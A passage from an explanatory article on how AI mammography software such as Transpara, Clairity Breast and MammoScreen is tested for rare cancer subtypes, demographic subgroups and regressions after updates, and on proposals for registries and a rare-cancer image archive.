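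The United States has a precedent in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of registries that links mammograms to cancer diagnoses. The consortium supplied the data for both large studies of older CAD software. The first study raised doubts about CAD that no single clinic could have substantiated, but it came out nine years after the FDA approved CAD.

Manufacturers could also publish more of the test results they already have. The FDA's summary for Transpara 2.1.0 describes a test on 129 lobular cancers, 432 ductal cancers and 183 cases of DCIS, but reports only that no subgroup deviated from the rest. It does not list rarer types separately. One subgroup, asymmetries, had only 52 cases. An observed sensitivity of 80% in a group that small would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so finding no deviation is weak reassurance.

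The results for Clairity Breast, which predicts a woman's risk of cancer rather than detecting tumours, are a better model. The developer had to show that predicted risks matched actual risks in each group. The table of results, reproduced by Innolitics, says "Not Demonstrated" for women with implants, Asian women, women under 50 and women aged 65 or over. This tells a clinic which groups lack that evidence, though the predictions may still be accurate for them.

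An amendment to European law will make such checks for bias easier but will not require them. Orrick explains that developers may process sensitive personal data to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards, such as limits on access.

### Retesting after an update

A new version of the software can miss cancers that the old one found, even if it is better on average. The FDA has accepted a plan under which Therapixel can extend MammoScreen 4 to other makes of X-ray machine without applying for a new clearance each time. The company must first show that the software works about as well on the new images. According to the FDA, the confidence interval for the difference in AUC must not extend more than 0.02 below zero for most settings. Users get at least two weeks' notice by email and can opt out of the update.

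This is a sensible safeguard against a general decline, but overall AUC, like overall sensitivity, is an average weighted by how common each type of cancer is. If the AUC for a type that makes up 1% of cancers fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.004. For a type that makes up 5% of cancers, the same drop would lower it by 0.02.

A clinic can run its own test before it starts using a product or accepts an update. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's test of Transpara, described earlier, 73% of the cancers found at screening received a high-risk score, although the manufacturer's benchmarks had led the hospital to expect more than 90%, AuntMinnie reports. But a clinic's own test may include very few rare cancers. A type that makes up 1% of cancers would appear only about twice in a group of 200.

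Testing on old images could also avoid the 17-year wait. A national archive could assemble several hundred mammograms of rare cancers from past years and run every new version of the software on them within days. Because the old and new versions would score the same images, reviewers could identify each tumour that only the old version flagged. The archive would have to keep these images out of the companies' training data, because training on them could inflate the software's results. It would also need to add images from new X-ray machines regularly, and it could include only cancers that someone had eventually diagnosed.
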